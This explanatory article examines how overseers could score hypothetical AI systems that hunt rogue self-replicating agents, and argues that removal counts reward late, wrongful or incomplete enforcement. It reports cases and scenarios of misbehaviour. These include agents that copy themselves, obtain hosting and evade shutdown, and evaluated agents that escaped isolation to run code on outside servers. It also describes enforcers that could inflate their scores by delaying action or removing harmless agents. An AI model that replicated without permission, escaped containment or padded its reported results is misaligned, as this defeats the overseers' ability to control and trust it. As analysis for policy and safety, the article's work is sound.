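# Crediting AI enforcers for rogue replication that never happened

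## What is an AI enforcer, and what is the prevention paradox?

An AI enforcer is an AI system whose task is to prevent, find or shut down rogue AI agents. An agent is a program built around a language model that plans a step, carries it out with software tools, checks the result and repeats the process, often for hours without a person involved. The behaviour that most calls for an enforcer is rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself and keeps the copies running without the permission of anyone responsible for it. AI enforcers are so far a proposal. Any institution that used one would soon have to decide whether it was doing a good job.

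Suppose two companies rent out computing power, and each runs an AI enforcer on its network. Over a year, the first enforcer reports hundreds of shutdowns of rogue agents and the second reports almost none. An overseer, meaning the person or institution that judges enforcers and decides which to keep, fund or copy, cannot rank the two on those figures, even though the first looks better. The second may have checked new customers so carefully, and refused stolen payment cards so quickly, that hardly any rogue agent got started. It would also report almost no shutdowns if it had missed every rogue agent on the network, or if nobody had tried anything that year. And many of the agents the first enforcer shut down may have been doing legitimate work.

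Public health officials and disaster planners call this difficulty the prevention paradox. When prevention works, the harm doesn't happen, which removes the evidence that the prevention was needed. Hardly anyone has written about how to score AI enforcers, so much of what we can say about it is inferred from older fields such as policing and counterterrorism, which have had this problem for decades.

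### Two ways for an agent to copy itself

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes rogue replication as a failure of the routine process of switching agents off. An agent, or a small set of them, becomes able to copy itself, secure computing power and evade shutdown. The organisation that deployed it believes the job is over, while a "shadow population" keeps using resources and taking actions that still trace back to that organisation.

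How hard an agent is to stop depends heavily on what it copies. A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. An agent that copies the weights has the whole model and no longer needs any company's servers to run. But the weights are large. A model with 500 billion of them, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte and needs powerful hardware at the other end. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity whose remarks appear in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, argued that sending even 100 gigabytes through a company network each time the agent moved to a new machine would make so much noise that defenders would almost certainly catch it.

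Smaller models weaken that objection. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a possible replicator small enough to run on smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Its numbers might take days to double, but there would be no central point from which to shut it off. A replicator also wouldn't always have to copy its weights from one machine to the next, since it could download them again from a public hub.

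An agent can also spread without copying the language model it runs on. OpenClaw, released in January 2026, is an open-source framework that sets up each agent from a few text files, totaling roughly 50 kilobytes, that hold its personality and instructions. The framework is free to download, and a company usually hosts the language model and sells access to it. To replicate, the agent creates a server at a hosting company, installs the framework, copies its files there and starts the program. An owner may have good reasons to order this, but it is rogue replication when the agent does it without anyone's permission.

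A copy made from text files depends on other people for hosting, model access and usually some money, and any of these providers can cut it off. The agent can respond by switching to a model with freely downloadable weights, looking for a free hosting plan or taking payment in cryptocurrency. It is also hard to notice, because to its host it resembles any other web application that sends requests to a language model. Still, an enforcer has several ways to stop it. There are fewer ways to stop an agent that carries its own weights onto hijacked devices, so enforcement relies more on securing devices beforehand and finding the copies afterwards. Text-file agents would probably cause the same kinds of harm as computer viruses, such as scams, spam and stolen computing time. A capable model that runs on its own weights outside human control is more dangerous.

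### How far it has come by December 2026

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) showed that AI models can already copy themselves from machine to machine in test networks without human help. As of early December, no self-sustaining population of rogue agents was publicly known.

O'Reilly, commenting on the May study, knew of nobody who had done the same in the wild with a locally run language model. Five months later, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorted the year's incidents by type. By then, AI systems had broken into computers they had no right to enter and out of environments meant to hold them. Sourbut called full escape still hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". At the end of October, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) likewise described a future that Anthropic expects soon,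 and a threat less novel than it seems.

Experts disagree about how soon rogue replication could become possible. Zhou and Freeman calculated that if small models kept improving at their historical rate, by the end of 2026 they would match the models that can already replicate in simplified tests, and that small replicators carrying their own weights might be possible soon after. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) collected the reactions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the technical paper interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider after the summer's incidents, but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

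The best known of those incidents gives some reason to doubt that all such incidents are known. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, so the agents' developer noticed after the victim did. A small population of text-file agents that paid its bills and disrupted nobody could plausibly go unreported for much longer.

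People can also suspect a rogue AI where there was none. When outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on an unnamed contact's theory that a superintelligence might be responsible. As IBTimes UK reported, the causes appear to have been a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug. If an AI enforcer had been operating that month, people might have given it some credit for the recovery.

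### Who has proposed AI enforcers

The broadest proposal comes from Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, which urged the United States to build a "digital immune system". Defensive models would learn what normal activity looks like in places such as a power grid or a laboratory that makes DNA to order. They would flag departures from it and act to contain a threat before any person had noticed. Nouri discusses the malicious use of AI in general and does not mention replication, but the design would extend to it fairly easily. A hosting company's model could learn how ordinary customers behave and flag an account that keeps opening further accounts to install the same agent. Nouri also noted that organisations will want proof that a defensive agent protects them, and called for a public-private coalition to set standards and test the tools. The article does not address how to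 score an agent that has had no threats to fight.

An enforcer that travels through networks looking for rogue agents resembles one, so a host or model supplier might well shut it down. One suggested answer is for a recognised body, perhaps a security agency, to use a private cryptographic key to sign each defensive agent, together with a unique identifier and a time stamp. Hosts and suppliers could then verify that the agent was legitimate. The signature would expire after a fixed period, so a stolen one would work only for a limited time, and the agent should shut itself down when its signature expires. A password would be simpler but would probably leak. Alternatively, an agent could prove that it runs on the agency's own servers. Letting defensive agents copy themselves looks like a bad idea, because a copy that drifted from its instructions would be a rogue replicator with a valid signature.

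The most ambitious and most remote version comes from Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on space settlement. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a "nightwatchman", an AI far beyond human ability that would hold decisive power in whatever colony the probe founded. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, a government that does nothing but protect people and their property and enforce contracts. The nightwatchman would enforce a short universal code against seizing what belongs to others, endangering the universe and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It would monitor industry and computing in its star system and let no further probe leave without a copy of itself aboard.

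The AI enforcer, or nightwatchman, has to prevent violations because it cannot usefully punish them. If an aggressor conquered a neighbouring galaxy, the news might take millions of years to arrive, and whoever received it would have little reason to mount an expensive expedition. Some of the feared acts would leave nobody to punish them. Forethought acknowledges that a single bug shared by identical nightwatchmen would put every colony at risk, and its support for the idea depends on strong guarantees that the system would enforce only the narrow code.

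Part of this reasoning applies to today's internet, though none of it is a plan for it. Reid and colleagues note that once a self-sustaining population of agents is loose in an open environment, no party has the power to shut all of it down. When cleanup is that unreliable, most of an enforcer's value must come from prevention, which is also the part of its work that an overseer would find hardest to see. If a colony kept the code for a million years, its nightwatchman would have little to show for it, whether it had prevented violations or the colonists had never wanted to break the code.

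Parts of these systems already operate. Banks use models that flag fraudulent transactions within milliseconds, and large email providers use similar models against phishing. Nouri counts both as early defensive AI. An organisation can also limit its own agents by capping their number, spending and use of computing power. But no AI enforcer is publicly known to search the open internet for rogue replicators, and Reid and colleagues explain why one is unlikely to appear by itself. The operator of a shared platform can watch how agents interact, but the open internet has no such operator, so there is no natural place to watch from and nobody responsible for watching. Methods for combining the partial views of many organisations are at an early stage.

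### Removal, denial and deterrence

An enforcer can reduce rogue replication at several points, each of which leaves a very different record. If an agent tries to set up copies of itself at a hosting company with a stolen payment card, each try is an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If the copies start running, and an enforcer judges them rogue and shuts them down, each shutdown is a removal. The number of removals that an enforcer reports in a period is its removal count. Shutting down a legitimate agent by mistake is a wrongful removal, and the removal count includes it unless somebody checks. A rogue agent that starts running and that nobody removes is a survivor.

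Denial comes earlier, closing off money, computers or access so that attempts fail or are not worth making. The hosting company might reject the card, ask for proof of identity, or limit how many servers a new customer can start in the first week. Deterrence means that whoever would have made the attempt does not, because they expect to be caught, stopped or punished. This may be a person who was thinking of releasing a self-copying agent. It is much less clear whether the agent itself could be deterred.

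Denial and deterrence overlap in practice, since an identity check that stops one person will discourage another who hears about it. Denial tends to leave a record, such as a declined card or an abandoned application, while deterrence leaves none. Even so, most declined cards have nothing to do with AI agents. Quiet prevention is the harm that either one averts when there is no removal to record. Its size depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the enforcer had been absent or different, which no log contains.

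### Two meanings of "prevention paradox"

The phrase "prevention paradox" originally meant something else. Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, used it in 1981 for the observation that a measure which greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. For example, most people who wear a seat belt on a given day would have arrived safely without one. Rose's paradox holds even if we know exactly how many lives a measure saves, because it concerns how small the benefit is for each person.

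The everyday meaning of "prevention paradox", which some writers call the preparedness paradox to avoid confusion, concerns evidence. Programmers spent years before 2000 correcting software that stored the year as two digits. When the date passed with few serious failures, many people decided that the danger had been a myth. They may have been partly right, since countries that had spent far less also had little trouble, and people still argue about how much of the work was necessary. The paradox would disappear if anyone could observe what would have happened without the work. It also gives no reason to treat a quiet year as evidence of an AI enforcer's success, since an enforcer that had done nothing could appeal to it just as easily.

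AI enforcers would probably run into both versions of the paradox. Rose's version would be a problem for the hosting company, which has to check every customer's identity though almost none of them is launching a rogue agent, and for the customers, who are each inconvenienced for very little individual benefit. The everyday version would be a problem for the overseer, who has to compare two reports when one has almost nothing in it.

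## Why does a removal count favour the enforcer that intervenes often?

An AI enforcer that gets better at catching rogue agents may have fewer to catch. In a simple model, a network with no enforcer would have 1,000 attempts at rogue replication a year. An enforcer catches a share p of the attempts that go ahead. Those who might make an attempt know roughly how good the enforcer is, and fewer of them try when the risk of capture is higher. If attempts fall in direct proportion to that risk, 1,000(1 − p) go ahead. The enforcer removes 1,000p(1 − p) rogue agents, and the other 1,000(1 − p)² keep running.

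| Share caught (p) | Attempts | Removals | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The weakest and strongest enforcers both report 90 removals, the weakest because it misses nine attempts in ten and the strongest because it faces only 100 attempts. The middle enforcer reports 250, the highest count that any value of p can produce. An overseer who chose by count would pick the middle enforcer, which leaves 25 times as many survivors as the strongest.

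The count is the number of attempts multiplied by the share caught, and attempts fall as that share rises. When an enforcer improves from 0.1 to 0.2, the share caught doubles and attempts drop only from 900 to 800, so its count rises from 90 to 160. When it improves from 0.8 to 0.9, the share caught rises by an eighth but attempts halve, so its count falls from 160 to 90. Even if attempts fall in a less regular way, an enforcer that doubles the share it catches will report fewer removals only if attempts fall by more than half. That would take a strong deterrent effect, though arrests for some crimes do seem to fall as police forces grow.

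### If deterrence is weaker

The model assumes that an enforcer which caught everything would face no attempts at all. We can relax this by letting attempts fall to 1,000(1 − dp), where d measures the strength of deterrence. It is 1 in the original version, and 0 if nobody takes any notice of the enforcer. The three enforcers would then report these removals:

| Strength of deterrence (d) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
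|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 375 | 495 |
| 0.8 | 92 | 300 | 252 |
| 1 | 90 | 250 | 90 |

With no deterrence, the removal count ranks the enforcers correctly. It still does when d is 0.5, though the strongest enforcer's lead over the middle one shrinks from 400 to 120. Once d passes about 0.71, the count puts the middle enforcer ahead of the strongest. The number of survivors falls as p rises at every value of d, so an overseer who could count survivors would always rank the enforcers correctly.

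Nobody has measured d for rogue AI agents. If the agents and the people who launch them turn out to be hard to deter, the removal count will be a better score than it is in the original model.

The model also assumes that would-be attackers know how good the enforcer is. If an enforcer improved without anyone noticing, the number of attempts would at first stay the same, and its count would rise because it caught more of them. The count would then drop once attackers learned of the improvement and attempted less, and an overseer comparing one year with the next could easily mistake this for a decline in performance.

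### Attempts that leave nothing to remove

Denial lowers the removal count even when deterrence does nothing. On a network where d is 0, an enforcer that catches half of the 1,000 rogue agents that start running reports 500 removals and leaves 500 survivors. If it also rejects four-fifths of attempts at sign-up, for instance by refusing stolen payment cards, only 200 agents start running, so it reports 100 removals and leaves 100 survivors. Its removal count falls by 80% even though 400 fewer rogue agents remain at large.

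An overseer could also ask how many attempts were rejected, but those are hard to count. Facebook's automated systems for removing fake accounts are among the closest existing systems to an AI enforcer, and they have had this problem for years. *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?* (Schultz, 2019) explains that the company's published figure leaves out accounts that its systems block before they are created. Facebook sometimes blocks a whole range of internet addresses from reaching the site, so nobody can know how many accounts people at those addresses would have tried to open. Schultz, the company's head of analytics, could only estimate that it prevented millions of accounts a day. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* still excludes blocked attempts.

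Crude attacks can dominate the count of fake account removals that Facebook publishes. If a spammer creates a million accounts from one address, Facebook's systems spot and delete them at once, and the company reports a million more removals although hardly any user was at risk. This may explain some of the swings from quarter to quarter. Meta (2026) told a committee of the UK Parliament that Facebook removed 1.4 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2024, 687 million in the second quarter of 2025 and about 1.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

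Schultz preferred to measure prevalence, the estimated share of active accounts that are fake. It corresponds to survivors in the model. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Between those quarters, removals rose by more than half. An overseer who saw only the removals might have thought the enforcers did well at the end of 2025, even though more fake accounts were getting past them.

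Attackers who keep trying can raise the count much further. Suppose nobody is deterred, and everyone whose agent is removed launches another until one survives. An enforcer that catches nine attempts in ten will remove an average of nine agents per attacker. With 1,000 attackers, it will report about 9,000 removals, yet every attacker will end up with a rogue agent running. Blocking the attackers' accounts after the first attempt would eliminate most of the removals the enforcer could report.

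### Waiting, and making mistakes

An enforcer can also raise its count by acting late. Suppose a rogue agent doubles its numbers every day. If the enforcer shuts it down at once, it reports one removal. If it waits five days and then shuts down every copy, it reports 32. By then the copies have run for 31 agent-days in total, during which they could send spam, steal computing time or break into other machines. Zhou and Freeman's small replicator might well be slower. At three days per doubling, the enforcer would have to wait 15 days to report 32 removals.

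The late clean-up is also less likely to be complete. If the enforcer finds 90% of the 32 copies, it reports 29 removals and misses three. Three days later, those three have become 24, and the enforcer can report another batch of removals.

An overseer can't simply forbid delay, because an enforcer that watches an agent for a few days may learn who launched it, who pays for its servers and where the other copies are. Counting each family of copies as one removal would stop delay from raising the count, if somebody could work out which copies belong to which family. That might be difficult with text-file agents, which can rewrite the files that identify them.

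Wrongful removals also raise the count. Suppose a million legitimate agents run on the same network, and the enforcer mistakenly shuts down one in 10,000 of them, adding 100 to its total. The strongest enforcer in the original model would then report 190 removals, more than half of them wrongful. An enforcer that made the same mistakes but found no rogue agents would report 100, more than the 90 the strongest enforcer would report if it made no mistakes. Successful prevention increases the proportion of removals that are wrongful, because it reduces the number of rogue agents but not the number of legitimate ones.

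An error rate of one in 10,000 is not unusually high. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. A rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion items. For a short time in late 2025, a software bug more than doubled the number of mistakes. A similar bug would make an AI enforcer look more effective by removal count unless somebody checked its removals afterwards.

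### When overseers copy the highest scorers

Software is easy to copy, so an overseer who liked one enforcer's results could soon have thousands of copies. Suppose the overseer starts with equal numbers of three variants, which catch 10%, 50% and 90% of attempts. Each enforcer polices its own area, with 1,000 would-be attempts and full deterrence. After every round, the overseer replaces the whole set, copying each variant in proportion to the removals it reported.

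The middle variant's share rises from a third to 250/430, or about 58%, after one round. It reaches 79% after two rounds and 91% after three, when the strongest variant's share is about 4%. The weakest variant's share shrinks just as fast, so the average number of survivors per area falls from 357 to 264 over the three rounds, and an overseer following the results might believe the method was working. But further copying lowers the average only to 250, whereas giving every area the strongest variant would have lowered it to 10. If the overseer had started with only the two better variants, three rounds of copying would have raised average survivors from 130 to about 239.

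This result depends on each variant having its own area. If all three guarded parts of one network, and attackers couldn't tell which enforcer they would meet, the number of attempts would depend on the average risk of capture. Each enforcer would face 500 attempts, and they would report 50, 250 and 450 removals. The strongest would have the highest count, so copying the enforcer with the highest count would spread the strongest one. The count therefore misleads most when attackers know which host has the good enforcer, as they might if hosts advertised their security or attackers shared information.

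Variants that delay would spread much faster. If one enforcer in 1,000 waits five days and the rest act at once, the slow one reports 32 times as many removals as each of the others. Under the same copying rule, its variant would make up about 3% of all enforcers after one round, half after two and 97% after three.

This can happen even if no enforcer wants a high score. One variant may leave rogue agents running for longer because its settings demand more evidence before it acts. Another may shut down each copy but leave open the account that launched it, and so find a new copy there the following week. A third may label harmless agents rogue because its threshold is low. Engineers could have chosen each of these settings for an innocent reason. An overseer who copies whichever variants report the most removals then spreads these settings, and may never learn what the successful variants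 have in common.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* argues that AI makes this worse. People have to understand how an evaluation works before they can exploit it, and they often ignore even obvious ways of doing so. When a score feeds directly into a model's training, the model can adapt to it without anyone planning the change. The argument is weaker for a finished model that is only being tested, because the test doesn't alter it. But a developer who trained an AI enforcer by rewarding removals would favour frequent intervention within a single model, as the overseer does by copying variants, and would do so over many more rounds.

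### The body count in Vietnam

Nobody has yet judged AI enforcers by their removals, so evidence about how this works in practice has to come from people. The best-known case is the American body count in the Vietnam War. The United States never allowed its army to launch large ground invasions of North Vietnam or Laos, so commanders hoped to kill communist soldiers in the South faster than the other side could replace them. Moïse describes in *The War in Numbers* how headquarters pressed unit commanders to report high counts. A low count hurt an officer's chances of promotion, and officers commonly counted civilians caught in the crossfire or made up a figure. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded US forces against Iraq, recalled inventing numbers to satisfy callers on the radio.

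In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, sent a questionnaire to 173 generals who had held command in Vietnam, and 64% of them completed it. Jones recounts that 61% of those who replied said body counts were "often inflated".

In Operation Speedy Express, the most notorious example, the 9th Infantry Division claimed 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 people it said it had killed, although the guerrillas were known to be well armed. *A My Lai a Month* puts American deaths in the operation at 267 and describes a soldier who took part and later wrote to the army's chief of staff that the division's atrocities amounted to a My Lai massacre every month. The figures can't show exactly how many of the dead were civilians, but they are what we would expect if wrongful removals made up much of the count. The division's commander, Julian Ewell, was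 later promoted and given a higher command, so the army was rewarding the officer with the high count, much as an overseer might copy an enforcer variant with many removals.

The count also affected which work officers chose. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, points out that they usually held a field command for only six or twelve months. Building support for the government in a village takes much longer, and the body count was the one measure a commander could reliably raise before leaving. In the model's terms, officers had little reason to invest in denial.

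Measuring effort did similar damage at sea. In 1964 American advisers to the South Vietnamese navy began to judge coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. One of the navy's officers later recalled that the patrols moved to crowded fishing areas, where they could search many boats quickly, and away from the places where they were more likely to find the enemy. An AI enforcer with a quota could do the same by repeatedly scanning the busiest hosting companies.

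The total body count for the whole war may still have been fairly accurate. Askonas thinks it was within 15 or 20% of the truth, because much of it came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more careful. Moïse argues instead that troops could seldom inspect a place after bombing it, so many deaths went uncounted, and these at least roughly balanced the false claims. Moïse's explanation seems more convincing because it doesn't depend on counts of bodies that troops rarely saw. Under either explanation, the errors did not cancel out within each unit, so a general who ranked officers by body count would have rewarded the ones who exaggerated most. An overseer who wants to rank AI enforcers likewise needs an accurate count for each one.

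### The rat bounty in Hanoi

In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi feared that rats would bring bubonic plague to the city. It sent sewer workers to kill them, but the workers went on strike. It then offered residents a few cents for every rat's tail they delivered to a police station. The historian Michael Vann, whom Franceschini interviewed in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, found the daily tallies in a French archive, on about a hundred identical forms dated from April to July. The tallies began at a few hundred rats a day but were soon commonly between 7,000 and 14,000, and the highest recorded was more than 20,000.

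After three months the authorities discovered that people were farming rats. People were also cutting off rats' tails and releasing the animals to breed, and smugglers were bringing in rats from all over northern Vietnam. Because each tail was genuine, checking tails more carefully would not have exposed the farms.

The file contained no sign of this. Its numbers fall from thousands to dozens without explanation, and the last page lists zero rats killed. That zero could mean that the campaign had killed nearly every rat, or that residents had stopped bringing in tails. After first reading the file, Vann needed years of further research to piece the story together.

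The rats had arrived on ships and trains and multiplied in the new sewers the French had built under their part of the city. The bounty paid for dead rats but did nothing about the sewers. French officials eventually concluded that quarantining the sick and burning their belongings worked better against plague, though residents hated both.

Hanoi illustrates the breeding of targets, but it differs from the model because the rat farmers devised their scheme deliberately. AI enforcers might reach the same result through copying alone. A variant that removes each rogue copy but leaves its source in place is like a rat catcher who cuts off the tail and releases the rat, even if the variant has no plan to keep the supply going.

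### Emotet

The takedown of Emotet involved no cheating. Emotet was a network of infected computers whose operators sold access to other criminals. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took control of its infrastructure, several hundred servers around the world. According to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), they shut it down from the inside and redirected the infected machines to servers under police control. In April they had the malware uninstall itself from those machines.

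Emotet was sending infected emails again on 15 November 2021, as Duncan's *Emotet Returns* (2021) documents. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) explains that another criminal network, TrickBot, was installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled. G DATA (2021), a German security company, judged that the takedown had apparently destroyed the old network for good. The removals were therefore real and seem to have been permanent, but people who knew how to build the network were still free, and TrickBot could supply them with computers.

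The operation kept one of the most damaging criminal services on the internet offline for almost ten months, so it would be unfair to call it a failure. But under a removal count, the police would get the same credit whether the service had stayed offline for three days or ten years, and they would get credit again for taking down the new version.

Later takedowns show how much the length of the quiet can vary. Lumma, a program that steals passwords and financial data, infected nearly 400,000 Windows computers in the two months before Microsoft and the authorities moved against it in May 2025. SecurityWeek reported that its main developer confirmed the loss of thousands of domains. Yet heise online's *Comeback of Lumma and NoName057(16)* (2025) reports that Lumma's activity almost stopped, picked up again from early June and was back at its old level during July. DanaBot, which steals banking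 details, was gone for nearly six months after a similar operation, according to TechRadar's *DanaBot malware returns with a vengeance, targeting Windows devices*. Thousands of domains sounds like more than several hundred servers, though the two are not really comparable, and the operation with the bigger number was followed by a much shorter quiet.

Lumma's operators also learned not to rely so heavily on one hosting company, Cloudflare, and afterwards spread their servers among several, some of them in Russia. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) studied the FBI's seizure of 15 websites that sold attacks on other websites, and found that one had registered a spare domain months before. Three days after the seizure, the new address was among the million most visited sites in the world, and old customers could log in with the same passwords. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) notes that earlier actions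 against these services cut activity considerably, but often briefly, and that some of it moved to rival services.

Rogue agents could be easier to bring back than Emotet, whose operators had to infect computers again. Somebody who had kept a copy of a text-file agent could restart it in minutes on a rented server. An enforcer that removed it each time would build up a high removal count from that one agent.

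### What a count is still good for

A confirmed removal proves that a rogue agent existed and that the enforcer could find it, which is evidence that an enforcer that reports no removals has not provided. As long as attackers remain hard to deter and few hosts practise denial, the enforcers with the highest counts may well be the best, provided that someone checks for wrongful removals and delay.

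Removal counts are much more informative when the overseer also knows the number of attempts from another source. In the earlier example, two enforcers each reported 90 removals. If the overseer learns that the first faced 900 attempts and the second 100, it can work out that the first caught 10% and left 810 survivors, while the second caught 90% and left 10. It can do this whether or not anyone was deterred. But it still doesn't know why the second enforcer faced so few attempts, and it would need a better score than a removal count to give the enforcer credit for that.

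A large company can sometimes get this kind of information about its own platform. Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) describes how the company regularly samples the content people view and has reviewers check it to estimate how much the enforcers have missed. Facebook can draw these samples from everything on its site, but nobody has a list of every agent on the open internet to sample from.

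It may also help to keep counting removals but stop rewarding enforcers for them. Askonas suggests that body counts would have remained a valuable measure of progress if headquarters could have collected them in total secrecy. But the officers' careers depended on the figures they supplied. An overseer could likewise use removal counts only as information, for example to notice a sudden wave of attacks, and choose which enforcers to copy on other grounds.

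However, the figure for attempts has to come from a source independent of the enforcer. American strategy in Vietnam depended on comparing enemy losses with enemy strength, and the same headquarters estimated both. Its figure for communist political workers was 39,175 in January 1966 and did not change until October 1967. When analysts concluded that the real total was much higher, senior officers, worried about the press, suggested leaving out whole categories. At the end of January 1968, as the Tet Offensive began, headquarters listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese army units in the South. By July it had admitted that there had been 93,501. If an AI enforcer reported both its removals and the number of attempts, its overseer would have little reason to trust the ratio.

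## Has deterrence been measured where it reduces arrests?

Nobody has tested the removal model on AI agents, but economists have tested something close to it on police officers. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) covers 242 large American cities between 1981 and 2018. When a city hired more officers, it had fewer serious crimes, and its police made fewer arrests for them. Studies of deterrence on single streets, sometimes an hour at a time, have had less consistent results.

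### How more police can seem to cause crime

For decades, researchers struggled to show that police reduced crime. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) cites a 1988 survey of 22 papers, 18 of which found that more police went with more crime or made no difference. Cities with rising crime tend to hire more officers, so a simple comparison of cities makes police look ineffective even if they reduce crime.

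Economists address this problem with an instrument, something that changes the number of officers but has no other connection with crime. If crime falls where the instrument raised the number of officers, the extra officers are probably the reason.

Chalfin and colleagues used federal hiring grants as one instrument. Since 1994 the US Department of Justice has given cities money to hire more police, and different cities have received grants in different years. After the researchers controlled for which cities applied and what other police grants they received, the timing of an award should have had little to do with local crime. This let them examine what happened to crime when a grant enlarged the force.

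Their other instrument was a second count of the same officers. The FBI and the Census Bureau each record how many police a city employs, and both make mistakes. Random mistakes hide part of the link between police and crime, because some cities that appear to have hired officers did not. Chalfin and colleagues used the Census figure to predict the FBI figure, which keeps only the changes that appear in both. This does not correct for cities that hire because crime is rising, since both counts would record the new officers. They argue that budgets and politics keep most cities from hiring fast enough for this to matter much from one year to the next. This argument would be weak by itself, but the grants gave similar results.

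| Yearly change for each added officer | Using the second count | Using the grants |
|---|---|---|
| Homicides | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Serious crimes | −18 | −24 |
| Arrests for serious crimes | −0.97 | −1.6 |
| Arrests for minor offences | +7 | +22 |

The serious crimes include murder, rape, robbery, burglary and car theft. The minor offences include drug possession, disorderly conduct and breaches of the liquor laws. Part of the gap between the two homicide estimates comes from the years they cover. When the researchers used the second count only for the years since 1990, as they had to with the grants, the figure rose from 0.06 to 0.09.

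### What a tally of arrests would have rewarded

On these estimates, a city that hires 100 officers will have 6 to 10 fewer homicides a year and roughly 1,800 to 2,400 fewer serious crimes. Its police will make about 100 to 160 fewer arrests for serious crimes and 700 to 2,200 more for minor offences. If the mayor counts both kinds of arrest, the total rises by about 600 to 2,000 and the new officers look productive, but they get credit for catching people with drugs or alcohol and none for preventing homicides. If the mayor counts only arrests for serious crimes, the officers' score falls because they prevented some of those crimes.

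The minor arrests also have drawbacks. Per capita, arrests for drug possession and liquor violations rose 2.5 to 3 times as much for Black residents as for white residents, although Black residents also benefited about twice as much from the fall in homicides. Chalfin and colleagues estimate that hiring enough officers to prevent one homicide also leads to 7 to 10 police uses of force. They cite research suggesting that intensive minor arrests have only a modest effect on major crime. A city that rewarded total arrests would therefore encourage minor arrests, the part of police work with the weakest evidence behind it.

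Around the average for a sample of American cities, 1% more police officers meant about 1.1% less serious crime and 0.4% fewer arrests for it. Each crime became slightly more likely to end in an arrest, but crime fell enough that total arrests still dropped. The removal model would have predicted a rise in arrests, because in that model arrests peak when police catch half of all attempts, and these cities recorded about 5.7 serious crimes for every arrest. Either people respond to the police more strongly than they do in the model, or officers prevent a good deal of crime in ways that don't depend on the risk of arrest, for example by calming an argument before anyone is hurt.

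### Deterrence or incapacitation

Police can also reduce crime through incapacitation, since somebody in prison can't rob a shop, whether or not the prospect of prison frightens them. The difference matters when scoring enforcers, because only incapacitation requires an arrest. Chalfin and colleagues infer that the added officers worked mainly through deterrence, because arrests for serious crimes should have risen if the officers had worked by locking more people up.

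This is reasonable but not conclusive. A larger force might have caught a few very active offenders early, which would have reduced both crime and later arrests. Some of the people arrested for minor offences might otherwise have gone on to commit worse ones. The share of homicides for which police identified a suspect didn't change, so if the extra officers deterred killers, it was probably not by making them easier to catch.

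Kleck and Barnes raised a more basic objection in *Do More Police Lead to More Crime Deterrence?* (2014). They compared police per resident in 54 large urban counties with how residents perceived the risk of arrest, and found no relationship. If people don't notice that a force has grown, it is hard to see how the growth could deter them. A review by Lee, Eck and Corsaro (2016) of research from 1968 to 2013 also found that the average effect of force size on crime was small and not statistically significant.

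The review is the less worrying of the two, because many of the studies it pooled did little to correct for the tendency of high-crime cities to hire more police. Kleck and Barnes have a stronger point, at least against a model in which would-be offenders know how good the enforcer is. But a thief can avoid a car with a police officer standing beside it without knowing how many officers the city employs, and most of the people in the survey presumably had no plans to steal a car.

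Researchers can separate deterrence from incapacitation by looking at where and when crime falls. A thief in prison can't steal anywhere in the city, so incapacitation should reduce theft everywhere, while a guard should deter thieves only where they can see the guard. Deterrence can also start as soon as a law changes, which Kessler and Levitt used in a 1999 study of a California law that lengthened sentences for certain crimes. Offenders who would have gone to prison anyway would have spent the first years there even without the longer sentences, so any early fall in those crimes had to come from deterrence.

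### Guards in Buenos Aires

On 18 July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the Argentine government posted police around the clock at Jewish and Muslim institutions throughout the country. It chose these sites because terrorists might attack them, not because they had much ordinary crime. Economists call this a natural experiment because events assigned police to some streets and not others, much as a researcher might have.

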